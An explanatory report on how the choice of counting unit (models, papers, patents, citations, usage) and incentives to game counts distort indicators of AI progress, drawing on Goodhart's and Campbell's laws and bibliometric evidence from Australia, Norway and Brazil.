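# How the choice of counting unit distorts indicators of AI capability progress

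## What a counting unit is

Indicators of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are numbers that track how much AI systems can do and how quickly that changes. Many of them count things, such as the models companies release, the papers researchers publish, the patents offices grant, or the records systems break on standard tests. The counting unit is whatever the person counting decides should add one to the total. Two people who choose different units can find different leaders and different rates of progress in the same year.

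A common question of this kind is whether the United States or China leads in AI. The figures below all come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

| Indicator | United States | China | What adds to the tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | A model that the research group Epoch AI judged noteworthy, for each country where at least one of its authors works |
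| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | An English-language computer science publication on AI, for each country where an author works |
| Share of granted AI patents, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | A family of patents on one invention, for the country whose patent office granted it first |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 51.9% | 29.8% | A reference in a later patent to an AI patent granted in those years |
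| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 | One of the hundred papers, for each country where an author works |

The United States leads on three rows and China on two. The gap ranges from near parity on the most-cited papers to about six to one on patent grants. The database lacks a country for 39% of the papers, so the publication row is the least reliable. The rows do not contradict one another, because they count different things.

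Short labels can hide which unit was counted. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford's own summary of the survey, lists "citations" among the areas where China leads. That is true of citations to papers, of which China had 20.6% in 2024 and the United States 12.6%, but the United States leads in citations to patents. The patent-grant row covers only 2024, while the patent-citation row covers fifteen years, and the American share of grants was as high as 42.8% in 2015. The longer period therefore explains part of the gap between the American share of grants (12.1%) and of patent citations (51.9%), and only part comes from American patents drawing more citations each.

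Counting usage gives yet another answer. In July 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, were all Chinese, according to ChinaTechNews' *Big AI keeps making the same mistake about Chinese AI companies* (2026). The top one, from the phone maker Xiaomi, had handled 9.77 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. By September, China Daily had run the headline *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026), which does not mention who builds the strongest system.

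### What the counts stand for

An indicator is a number that stands in for something nobody can measure directly, as exam results stand in for how well a school teaches. The indicators in this report stand in for AI capability, meaning the range and difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can do.

Benchmark results are the counting unit closest to capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare one system with another or with last year's. MNIST, an early benchmark, tests the recognition of handwritten digits. ImageNet, a later one, tests the recognition of images and was deliberately hard when it appeared. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends reading benchmark results alongside counts of papers to see whether a rush of research in a field has improved the systems. Paper counts measure research activity, which can grow for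 years without much improvement in the systems.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that it acquired in training. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The term has no agreed boundary, and models drop out of the category as newer ones arrive. A model release happens when a developer gives outsiders access to a model. Some developers sell access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model while it stays on the developer's machines. Others publish the parameters for anyone to download. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 45 were released through an API. The same breakdown includes a category for unreleased models, so "notable model" and "model release" are different counting units.

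### Five choices inside a count

Choosing a unit involves five smaller choices, which are easier to see in an ordinary object than in an AI model. In *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!*, Taycher (2010), a Google engineer, tried to work out how many books exist. Taycher started from close to a billion library and publisher records and arrived at a total of 129,864,880.

The individuation rule determines whether two things count as one unit or two. Taycher counted a hardcover and a paperback of the same text as two books, and several pamphlets that a library had bound together as one. He could not rely on existing catalogue numbers, because he found as many as 1,500 different books under a single ISBN, the publishing trade's standard identifier, and one Italian edition of a Dan Brown novel under five catalogue numbers. Grouping the records that described the same volume reduced the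 total to about 210 million. Patents need a similar rule because an inventor may file for the same invention in several countries, so Stanford HAI counts each family of such filings once.

The next element is the admission threshold, the bar a thing must clear to be counted. Taycher's 210 million still included maps, sound recordings, about a thousand T-shirts and a turkey probe catalogued as an April Fools' joke. Removing everything that was not printed and bound left 146 million, and removing serials and government documents left the final figure. In AI, the threshold can distort a count far more. GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, held about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, but only 206,880 had at least ten stars, the site's equivalent of a "like". A ten-star minimum therefore removes about 96% of the total. The growth curve looks much the same either way, so the threshold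 matters much more for measuring how many serious projects exist than for measuring how fast they multiply.

Changing the counting unit can reverse a country ranking. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) put China first, with 1,509 of the 3,755 large models released worldwide by July 2025. Counts of notable models, which must meet a much higher bar, give the opposite order.

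Counting papers by country requires a rule for papers with authors in more than one country. If an author in France and an author in Italy write a paper together, full counting credits each country with one paper, and fractional counting credits each with half. Stanford HAI uses full counting, so a paper with two authors in the United States and one in China adds one to each country's total. In the most-cited list, the ten places with the most credits have 155 between them for 100 papers.

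Country totals also depend on how the credit rule defines a country. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the 100 most-cited papers. If at least six of those have no author in mainland China, adding Hong Kong to China puts China ahead of the United States by at least 47 to 46. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's briefing for investors, shows the same comparison with a note that China includes Hong Kong. For patents, credit goes to the office that granted first, so an American company that gets its first grant in Beijing adds one to China's total.

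A unit's weight is how much it adds to the total. A library can count a pamphlet and an encyclopaedia as one each, or weight them by how often people borrow them. The list of the 100 most-cited papers gives each of those papers a weight of one and the rest of the roughly 258,000 AI publications of 2024 a weight of zero. This rule could also be described as a very high threshold, and in practice weights and thresholds overlap.

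Last, the snapshot is the state of the database on the day of the count. Taycher regrouped his records twice a week and said his total was good "at least until Sunday." The figures for notable models come from a snapshot of 12 February 2026. Epoch AI keeps adding models from earlier years, so next year's survey may give a different total for 2025.

A single line of arithmetic holds all five choices. The count for country *c* is

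count(*c*) = sum of weight(*u*) × share(*c*, *u*), over every unit *u* that clears the threshold.

The individuation rule determines what counts as a unit *u*, the snapshot determines which units the database contains, and share(*c*, *u*) is the credit rule. For the paper with two American authors and one in China, full counting gives each country a share of 1, while fractional counting by author gives the United States 2/3 and China 1/3. A plain tally sets every weight to one, which is as much a choice as any other weighting.

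A purpose can justify a counting rule. Google wanted to scan books, including every edition of *Hamlet* with its own foreword, so it had a good reason to count editions separately. A scholar listing Shakespeare's plays has an equally good reason to count *Hamlet* once. Weinberger (2010), replying to Google's total in *how many books*, therefore goes a little too far in arguing that books are too important and too old for any definition of them to be other than arbitrary. Problems arise when someone uses a total for a purpose other than the one its rule was chosen for, as often happens with AI counts.

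### Who uses the counts

Governments use indicators of AI progress to judge where their country stands and what to fund or regulate. CSET has proposed that the US government continuously monitor publication patterns and benchmark results so that officials notice significant advances early. A Chinese state research academy publishes its own totals. According to Xinhua's *China home to over one-third of world's AI large language models* (2024), it counted 1,328 large language models worldwide, 36% of them Chinese, with the United States in first place. A tally published a year later put China first.

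MUFG's briefing reports that the cumulative number of AI models in the US grew nearly sevenfold from 2018 to 2025, to close to 2,000, while the number in China grew 22-fold. These multiples depend heavily on how small the starting numbers were, which a hurried reader may not check.

Journalists can find a leader for their headline in any survey that uses many counting units. *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), a story about the Stanford survey by China's state news agency, Xinhua, names in its title two of the units on which China is ahead. That headline is accurate, but so is "US leads in notable models", which an American newspaper could have written from the same chapter.

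Forecasters extend the counts into the future, so a unit that changes meaning partway through the series affects them more than most users. AI companies cite records and releases to win customers, staff and capital. Stanford HAI points out that organisations with a stake in the technology's success, which include these companies, also generate much of the field's data.

### Three faults

People who distrust a count tend to call it inflated. Often the fault is something else, and the remedy is different.

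A counting unit can measure something other than capability. The number of models that meet a notability threshold in a year, for example, does not measure how good the best ones are. The count fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, yet in a single year the best systems went from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Late additions to the database may raise the 2025 count somewhat, but hardly enough to show a comparable rise. Output figures also do not settle which sector is ahead. Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11.5%, while in 2025 companies produced 87 of the notable models and universities one.

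A second fault is that units can differ in size. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, has nearly 90 times as many parameters as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, yet a plain tally of models counts each as one. That makes the tally a very poor measure of computing effort, but it may be roughly right as a measure of capability, because the two models get comparable results on several benchmarks. Uneven units do less harm when the mix of large and small stays constant, because totals still rise and fall with the quantity they stand for. They mislead when the mix differs between the countries or years being compared. Patent counts are likely to have this problem, since the standards for granting patents vary by country.

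Both of these faults distort a count even when everyone is honest. Inflation is a rise in the count with no matching rise in what it stands for. It happens only when somebody who gains from a higher number acts to raise it, for example by splitting one piece of work into several countable units.

China's 74.2% share of granted AI patents could mislead in three ways that are easy to confuse. Patents may be a poor guide to capability in any country. Chinese patents may represent smaller advances on average. About 44% of them still have no citation ten years after publication, against 19% of American ones, although inventors everywhere tend to cite their compatriots, which makes the comparison less reliable. Or applicants may be filing to hit targets. The share alone cannot distinguish these problems, so evidence of inflation has to come from elsewhere, such as a jump in filings just after a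 reward is introduced. The remedy depends on the problem. If patents are the wrong unit, the analyst needs another one. If they are merely uneven, weighting them by citations helps. If applicants are inflating the count, weighting may help only for a while, because applicants then have a reason to inflate citations too, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

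## How counts are inflated, and five tests of resistance

Most people know Goodhart's law as the rule that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. It has at least three versions, each by a different person, and they predict different things for a count of papers or models.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1971 the UK's monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money. The British economist Charles Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the attempt to operate it "troublesome and at times unhappy". At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he argued more generally that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. In a later recollection, reposted in *goodharts law* (2018), he described the line as a humorous throwaway. He had expected some relationships to weaken after the oil shock, but the worst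 breakdowns came where the authorities had chosen a quantity as their target.

Goodhart's version concerns a relationship between two quantities, which can fail without anyone cheating. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that these relationships are real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Suppose a forecaster finds that for ten years every doubling of AI papers came with a steady improvement in AI systems. That relationship could be real and still depend on how universities happened to hire. A government that pays for papers in order to get the improvement changes those conditions, so the relationship may no longer hold.

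In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was police departments judged by the share of crimes they solve. Some left complaints unrecorded until they had solved them, which made the figure misleading. Others gave burglars lighter sentences for confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, including some they had probably not committed, which distorted the justice process as well. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with seeing the problem before Goodhart did.

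The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the famous version in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the spread of audit in British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in *Goodhart's Law*, a FORRT glossary entry for researchers). Her version is the easiest of the three to remember but the least careful, because it allows no degrees, whereas Goodhart wrote "tend to" and Campbell wrote "the more". Campbell's version fits AI counts best, because AI companies know that people are counting and can respond.

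### How the link breaks

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a count can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. The paper uses G for the goal and M for the metric that stands in for it.

In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random noise, so anyone who picks the highest M also picks for luck. For example, a ranking might score research groups by how many of the year's 100 most-cited papers they wrote. Citations depend partly on quality and partly on accidents such as a well-timed topic. The group at the top is probably good and probably also had a lucky year, so its count overstates its quality. Averaging over several years reduces the problem, but every imperfect metric has it to some degree.

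The extremal variant appears when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails far outside it. A researcher who writes four papers a year may well get more done than one who writes two, but a researcher with eighty is probably doing something else, such as adding their name to every paper from a large laboratory.

Causal failures come from whoever relies on the metric. For example, a government might notice that countries with capable AI laboratories also release many models, and pay its own laboratories to release models they would otherwise have kept in-house. The count would rise but capability would stay the same, because the releases had been a result of capability, not a cause of it.

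The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a company that learns newspapers rank laboratories by number of models might release one model in five sizes. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant with Campbell's law and with the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras until people began breeding the snakes.

Auditing companies helps only where a company is influencing the count. It does not correct errors caused by luck or by extending a trend line too far.

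### Moving a count without progress

Splitting, such as publishing a method and its evaluation as two papers, exploits the rule for what counts as one unit. Each paper contains real work, so a reader who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong with either.

Padding means adding units that barely meet the threshold for being counted. Campbell took an example from studies of Soviet industry. Factories judged by the number of items they made concentrated on the easiest ones, such as the smallest nails, while factories judged by total weight made the heaviest. Changing the unit only changed the kind of waste. An AI company pads when it releases a minor model mainly so that it will appear in a tally.

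With selection, a company makes many attempts and reports only the best. The reported result is genuine, but omitting the others is misleading. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper on AI, lists selective reporting among the practices that weaken the link between a benchmark score and the ability behind it. The others it names are training on data that includes the test questions and tuning a model to its raters' tastes.

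Relabelling changes the name or category of something that already exists. For example, ordinary software is called "AI", or a small update gets a new version number and counts as a new model. This is often the easiest way to inflate a count because it takes almost no work.

Organisations can also gain by under-counting. A company that must report every serious safety incident might log a week of related failures as one incident, and a developer might keep a model just under the size at which a regulation applies. Campbell recorded that American police under-reported crimes, or moved them into less serious categories, during President Nixon's crackdown on crime. He also passed on rumours that some schools gave their opening tests in a way that depressed the scores, because a low starting point would make later gains look larger.

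### A model of inflation

Suppose a company gains *b*, in publicity, investment or status, from every counted unit, including empty units, which have no progress behind them. The effort and risk of adding empty units amount to *c* for the first, 2*c* for the second, 3*c* for the third and so on, because a company uses its easiest tricks first and outsiders are more likely to notice the twentieth trivial release than the second. The company keeps adding empty units until the effort and risk of the next one would exceed *b*, which happens after *b*/*c* of them.

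If each counted release brings in publicity worth $100,000, the first empty release costs $10,000, and each further one costs $10,000 more than the last, the company makes ten. It spends $550,000 on them and gets $1 million worth of publicity. If the publicity per release doubles, it makes twenty. If every empty release cost the same, the company would make either none or as many as it could.

The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik have studied a more general version. In Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), the number that outsiders see is

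*x* = η + *m*βγ

where η is what the number would be if nothing depended on it, β is the reward for each extra point, γ is the individual's gaming ability and *m* is how easy the number is to manipulate in general. The simple model above is the same thing with *b* for β and 1/(*m*γ) for *c*.

The most useful result is that gaming distorts comparisons only when gaming ability, γ, differs between laboratories. If everyone has the same γ, everyone adds the same amount, and the counts still show who is ahead and by how much. For example, three laboratories might have made real progress of 10, 12 and 14. If each adds 2, the counts are 12, 14 and 16, and the order and the gaps stay the same. If they add 8, 2 and 0, the counts are 18, 14 and 14, so the weakest laboratory comes first and the other two tie.

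The second outcome can occur even if the laboratories want publicity equally. It is enough that the first empty unit costs laboratory A 1, laboratory B 4 and laboratory C 10, perhaps because C has stricter internal review. The table gives the counts at different values of *b*.

| Value of one counted unit | Lab A (real 10) | Lab B (real 12) | Lab C (real 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
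| 4 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| 8 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| 16 | 26 | 16 | 15 |

In the last row the order is exactly backwards, and the count ranks gaming ability fairly well. Frankel and Kartik (2019) prove a general form of this in *Muddled Information*. As the stakes rise, the observed number becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about what observers wanted to know. They also point out that showing the number to more observers can make it less informative for those who already had it. Something similar should happen to an AI tally as it spreads from specialists to journalists, investors and ministers, since every new audience raises *b*.

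The effect of gaming also depends on how much real progress varies between laboratories. If gaming ability is unrelated to progress, real differences account for *V*/(*V* + *W*) of the variation in counts, where *V* is the variance of real progress and *W* is the variance of what the laboratories add. When the two are equal, gaming accounts for half of the variation. If real progress had been 10, 20 and 30, the additions of 8, 2 and 0 would have given counts of 18, 22 and 30 and would not have changed the order. Counts are therefore more reliable for comparing a leader with a distant follower than for comparing close rivals, which is the comparison people usually ask about.

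Inflation that is equal across laboratories still distorts the trend. Suppose the three laboratories make no progress in the next year, but publicity becomes more valuable and each has 4 empty units instead of 2. Their counts go from 12, 14 and 16 to 14, 16 and 18, and the total grows by 14%. If the number of empty units stays constant, growth looks slower than it is. With 2 empty units each year, a laboratory that doubles from 10 to 20 real units appears to grow from 12 to 22, or by 83%.

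Frankel and Kartik recommend that whoever uses the number commit in advance to relying on it less than the data seem to justify, which gives people less reason to manipulate it. In their worked example, gaming ability varies as much as real quality and is unrelated to it. A user who takes each point at face value gives it a weight of 1. One who keeps re-estimating as people respond settles on about 0.68, and the best weight to commit to is 0.59. Under their formula, the average squared error is 1 whether the user ignores the number or takes it at face value, about 0.32 at a weight of 0.68, and about 0.29 at 0.59. Most of the gain in this case comes from accounting for manipulation at all. Committing to a lower weight can matter much more when the weakest contenders game the most, as laboratory A does.

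The advice works only where somebody controls the reward, and nobody sets the value of ranking at the top of an AI tally. A search engine, by contrast, sets its own rankings, and a ministry that pays universities per publication, as Australia and Norway have done, could pay less.

### Five tests

Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", or imagining how people would cheat a metric before adopting it. The five tests below do this for counting units. One test, the cost of an empty unit, comes directly from the model, and the other four check whether the tricks described above would work.

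| Test | Passes when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| What does an empty unit cost? | Making one costs every contender more than it brings in | At least one contender can add them for almost nothing |
| Can the unit be split? | Half the work counts as nothing, or the halves share the credit | Two halves count as two |
| Does the count rise with the number of attempts? | Failures count against the total, or everyone publishes how often they tried | Only successes are visible, so a bigger budget buys a bigger count |
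| Who decides what is admitted? | Someone with no stake in the total, using a written rule | The company whose units they are |
| Can an outsider repeat the count? | The list, the rule and the snapshot are public | The total comes from private records |

How hard a unit is to fake matters only relative to what someone would gain by faking it if people cared about the count. A number can stay accurate simply because nobody has a reason to inflate it. Campbell compared voting figures with census figures in Chicago. Officials took elaborate precautions with voting and few with the census, yet people trusted the census more, and he thought they were right. Jobs and money had long depended on the votes, whereas until recently almost nothing political had depended on the census.

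Whether a unit can be split to inflate a count depends on the counting rule as well as the object. Under Taycher's rule for counting books, a publisher could have doubled its total by issuing every hardback in paperback too. A runner can't turn one marathon into two by stopping halfway, because a marathon has a fixed length. Weighting can prevent inflation even when a unit splits easily, as long as the weights of the pieces add up to the weight of the whole.

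The question about attempts helps because the best of many tries tends to beat a single try even when nothing has improved, and inspecting single units will not reveal this. Dividing successes by attempts solves the problem only if outsiders can see how many attempts were made.

Admission is often a matter of degree. Anyone can open a project on GitHub, so a raw count of AI projects fails completely. Counting only projects with at least ten stars is better because other users decide which ones qualify, though stars may be as easy to buy as the fake product reviews that Frankel and Kartik mention. Epoch AI's list of notable models is better still because an outside group chooses them, but deciding what is "noteworthy" takes judgement, and another group would choose somewhat different models.

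To repeat a count, an outsider needs the exact rule, but publishing it also shows companies where the threshold is. Manheim discusses secrecy, randomisation and choosing the metric after the event as defences against gaming, and he accepts that secrecy reduces trust. For AI indicators, openness is probably worth the extra gaming, since much of the underlying data comes from organisations with an interest in the result. Openness is also the main protection against under-counting, because the other tests mostly concern units that should not be in the total, and a missing unit leaves nothing to examine.

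A unit can pass all five tests and still be a poor indicator. Height, for example, is hard to fake, easy to check and correlated with basketball skill, but as Manheim notes, the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest.

### When targets work

Evidence from Brazil contradicts the literal reading of Strathern's sentence, that attaching a reward to a measure always ruins it. The government created a national exam, the ENEM, in 1998 to show the public how well high schools were doing. In 2009 the federal universities, which are among the most selective in the country, began admitting students based on their ENEM scores. Some universities switched at once and others five or more years later, so similar students took the same exam with very different amounts at stake.

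Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, compared scores from when an exam decided university admission with scores from when it did not, and used official records to follow the students into higher education. When the exam decided admission, the correlation between scores and later outcomes, such as staying at university and graduating, was 10 to 30% higher. The results for earnings were inconclusive because the wage data came too early in the students' careers.

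Students did prepare for the test, and scores rose especially at private schools with exam-centred teaching. The gap between private and public school students widened by roughly 10%. But the preparation improved a broad range of skills, and private school students tended to improve most on those that best predict success at university. The ability to game the test was therefore part of what universities wanted to measure. Frankel and Kartik's advice assumes that manipulation produces nothing of value, and they acknowledge that the advice can reverse when it does.

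AI counts vary in how closely they resemble the Brazilian exam. A company that trains its models heavily on software repairs to claim a record probably ends up with models that are better at repairing software, whereas a company that splits one paper into three does not become more capable.

When a count becomes a target, it stays informative about progress only if real units are cheaper to produce than empty ones. If another real result costs a company $5 and another empty one costs $8, a reward of $6 per result leads the company to produce only real results, while a reward of $10 leads it to produce some of each.

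A ranking can stay correct when counts are inflated, as long as everyone inflates by about the same amount or the strongest contenders can inflate most easily. If the three laboratories had added 0, 2 and 8 to their true counts of 10, 12 and 14, the reported counts would have been 10, 14 and 22, which exaggerates the gaps but keeps the order.

Limits on inflation help most at the top of a ranking. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper about training AI systems against imperfect measures of what people want, uses the condition that the gap between the measure and the goal must have a thinner tail than the goal itself. In a tally, this means that very high totals must come from exceptional progress more often than from exceptional inflation. If outside checks keep every laboratory to at most 3 empty units, a laboratory with a count of 30 is certainly ahead of one with 15, since at least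 27 of its units are real, but a lead of 2 could consist entirely of empty units. The paper expresses doubt that anyone can establish the condition for general-purpose AI, because the gap can grow in any respect the measure leaves out. It should be easier to establish for a tally, because an auditor who can repeat the count can check a sample of the units and estimate how many are empty.

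## Counting papers

Governments have ranked countries by their number of scientific papers for decades, and some have paid universities for each paper. Papers therefore provide a much longer record than AI models of what happens to a count once money depends on it. Much of the argument over paper counts has been about how to credit papers with authors in more than one country.

### Full and fractional counting

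The difference between full counting, which gives each country on a joint paper a whole credit, and fractional counting, which shares one credit among them, can be written exactly. If paper *i* has *a*(*i*) authors and *a*(*c*, *i*) of them work in country *c*, then

full(*c*) = the number of papers for which *a*(*c*, *i*) is at least 1

fractional(*c*) = the sum of *a*(*c*, *i*) ÷ *a*(*i*) over all papers

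Fractional credits for one paper add up to one, so the country totals add up to the number of papers. With full credits, the country totals add up to more than the number of papers if any paper has authors from more than one country.

Take a paper with four authors. The first and third work in Canada, the second in France and the fourth in Japan.

| Counting method | Canada | France | Japan | Total |
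|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fractional, by country | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| First author only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

The proportional row uses a formula from *Methods for accrediting publications to authors or countries* (Egghe, Rousseau and Van Hooydonk, 2000). Author number *r* out of *a* gets 2(*a* + 1 − *r*) ÷ (*a*(*a* + 1)), so these four authors get 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula makes sense only where authors are listed in order of contribution, largest first. Researchers introduced 32 counting methods between 1981 and 2018, but only three appear in four or more research evaluations.

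To see how much the choice matters, Gauffriau and Larsen (2005) ranked 28 countries both ways by science and engineering papers per person in *Different Outcomes of Different Counting Methods for Publications and Citations*, using the US National Science Foundation's figures for 2001.

| Country | Papers per million people, full (rank) | Papers per million people, fractional (rank) | Papers with a foreign co-author |
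|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1,676 (1) | 1,126 (2) | 54% |
| Sweden | 1,602 (2) | 1,172 (1) | 46% |
| Iceland | 1,090 (6) | 600 (14) | 69% |
| United States | 798 (15) | 703 (12) | 23% |
| Japan | 503 (20) | 451 (19) | 20% |

Iceland lost 45% of its score and Japan 10%. A country's loss is the share of its papers that have a foreign co-author, multiplied by the average credit it loses on each of them. That average varies little, from 0.51 of a paper for the United States to 0.65 for Iceland, so nearly all the difference between countries comes from how often their researchers work with foreigners.

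*Comparisons of results of publication counting using different methods* (Gauffriau, Larsen and colleagues, 2008) found that one score in a database covering 1981 to 2002 was 72% lower under fractional counting than under full counting. Home authors must therefore have made up an average of 28% of the names on the international papers in that score, or less if it also included purely domestic papers. Readers often cannot tell which method was used. Gauffriau and Larsen noticed that the OECD used full counting in its 1999 statistics and fractional counting in 2001, and did not comment on the change.

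Gauffriau and Larsen (2005), in *Counting methods are decisive for rankings based on publication and citation studies*, prefer fractional counting. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-Normalized Citation Impact Indicators and the Choice of an Appropriate Counting Method*, give a good reason to agree. They imagine a world with two countries and four papers, which have 3, 6, 1 and 10 citations. Country A wrote the first two papers, country B wrote the third, and they wrote the fourth together. Dividing each paper's citations by the average of 5 gives scores of 0.6, 1.2, 0.2 and 2.0, so a score of 1 is the world average. Under full counting, A averages 1.27 and B averages 1.10, so both countries are above the world average. Under fractional counting, A averages 1.12 and B averages 0.80.

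The oddity arises because the most-cited paper counts twice. Stanford's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers also uses full counting and probably has the same problem, because international papers get more citations on average and are likely to be common on the list.

Fractional counting has critics too. In the 1980s British officials and researchers worried that British science was declining. Leydesdorff, in a mailing-list post titled *The continuation of "the decline of UK science"*, calls that decline an artefact, partly because fractional counting treated international collaboration as a loss. If British researchers write 100 papers a year and half of those papers gain one foreign co-author, Britain's full count stays at 100 but its fractional count drops to 75.

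Full counting errs in the other direction. If two countries write 100 papers each, and the next year write 75 each alone and 50 together, each country's full count rises by 25% to 125, although the total is still 200 papers. The better method depends on how much work a joint paper represents. Fractional counting treats every paper as the same amount of work however many people wrote it, while full counting treats each country's part of a joint paper as equal to a whole one. The truth is probably somewhere in between and differs by field.

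### More papers or more names

A rising paper count could mean that scientists have become more productive or that they are dividing their work into smaller papers. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, tracked the first 15 years of publishing by 41,427 researchers, who started between 1900 and 1998. They included only authors with at least three initials to avoid merging people with the same name.

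The number of papers per researcher held steady or rose in every discipline. The number of co-authors grew faster, from almost none at the start of the century to between two and seven per paper by the end, except in the arts and humanities. When Fanelli and Larivière divided each researcher's papers by the average number of co-authors, the increase disappeared. The adjusted figure was highest in the first half of the century and has been flat or falling in most disciplines since 1980. Researchers who started in 1998 were first author on about two fewer papers than those who started in 1950. Fanelli and Larivière conclude that fears of researchers publishing too many trivial papers, or splitting one study into several, are wrong or at least exaggerated.

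This result is good evidence against a large general increase in splitting, but it doesn't rule one out. If laboratories add the names of people who did little, dividing papers by the number of co-authors hides a real rise in papers per person who did the work. The sample also leaves out people who stopped publishing within 15 years, and it covers only North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Italy were exceptions, with the rate of first-author papers tripling after the 1980s.

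Fire and Guestrin (2018) analyze more than 120 million papers in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*. Output grew from about 174,000 papers in 1950 to over 7 million in 2014. Papers became shorter, while author lists, reference lists and the number of self-citations grew, and 72% of papers had no citations after five years. Fire and Guestrin see these trends as an example of Goodhart's law. The trends fit that reading, but they could also come from more scientists working in larger teams, and the study has no comparison group of researchers who weren't judged by these metrics.

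### Paying by the paper in Australia and Norway

Australia came closer to supplying a comparison group. Its universities began reporting their publications in 1993, and from 1995 a formula used the totals to share out research money. An article in *Nature* earned a university the same amount as one in an obscure journal, and a book earned five times as much. By 2002 each article was worth AU$3,307 to a university, up from AU$761 in 1996.

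Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index, a large database of articles, into quarters by how often other researchers cited their papers. She then tracked the share of papers in each quarter that came from Australian universities.

| Journals by citations per paper | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
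|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

One would expect sliced or padded papers to land in the bottom quarter, since minor work is easier to publish there. Hospitals, government agencies and CSIRO, the national research organisation, were not subject to the formula, and their output shows no turning point in those years. New universities produced less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers grew no faster than before.

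This is good evidence that the formula raised output. It is weaker evidence that academics split studies into several papers, because a journal's rank doesn't show whether a paper is half of a good study or all of a modest one. Academics also kept publishing in the better journals, where Australia's share rose too.

Butler's earlier claim about quality is weaker. Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) reports that Australia fell from 6th to 10th of 11 OECD countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993. The formula did not include publications until 1995, so it can't have caused that drop. Butler blamed a wider culture of evaluation that included the formula.

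Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, used longer time series and rejected Butler's conclusion. They found that the quality of Australian research rose along with its share of output, and they had trouble finding a decline even when they reconstructed her data. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, compared the two conclusions and asked how they could differ so much.

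Part of the answer may be that "impact" can mean total or average citations. If a country has 100 papers with 10 citations each and adds 50 with 4 each, its total rises from 1,000 to 1,200 but its average falls from 10 to 8. That cannot be the whole answer, since van den Besselaar and colleagues also report better quality. A problem with using a longer series is that it can include later changes, such as the tripling of the payment per paper between 2000 and 2002. It is fairly well established that payment raised output, but not that it lowered quality.

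Publishing more papers does not necessarily mean publishing worse ones. In *How Many Is Too Many?*, Larivière and Costas (2016) found that among 28 million researchers, those who published more tended to have a higher proportion of highly cited papers. This may be because abler researchers publish more, so it does not show what happens when a ministry pushes a researcher to write twice as many papers.

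A later Australian boom shows how the database can distort paper counts. One report found that the country's publications in the Web of Science more than doubled between 2006 and 2016 while the number of academics grew by a third, which implies about 50% more papers each. Anne-Wil Harzing, in *An Australian "productivity boom"?* (2018), accepts the figures but thinks it is a mistake to credit them solely to productivity. She offers the expansion of the database itself as another possible explanation. When a database adds a journal, all the journal's papers enter the count, including those that would have been written anyway.

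Publications decided only a small part of Australian universities' funding. About 5% of the block grant was for research, and publications decided 12.5% of that in 1996, or roughly 0.6% of the grant. Central Queensland University complained that compiling its list of publications cost more than the list earned. Academics seem to have responded more to the signal than to the money, as Butler suggests in describing how universities passed such signals down to departments. In 1999 the government proposed dropping publications from the formula. Over half of the universities earned more than the standard 10% of their main research grant from publications, and the universities argued successfully for keeping them.

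Norway linked funding to publications in 2005, with Australia's experience in mind. Its indicator gives more points for leading venues and splits the points for a joint paper among the contributing institutions. The aim was a single weighted indicator that makes output comparable across all fields (Sivertsen, 2018, *The Norwegian Model in Norway*). *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (2014) reports that the indicator distributes about 2% of the sector's funds.

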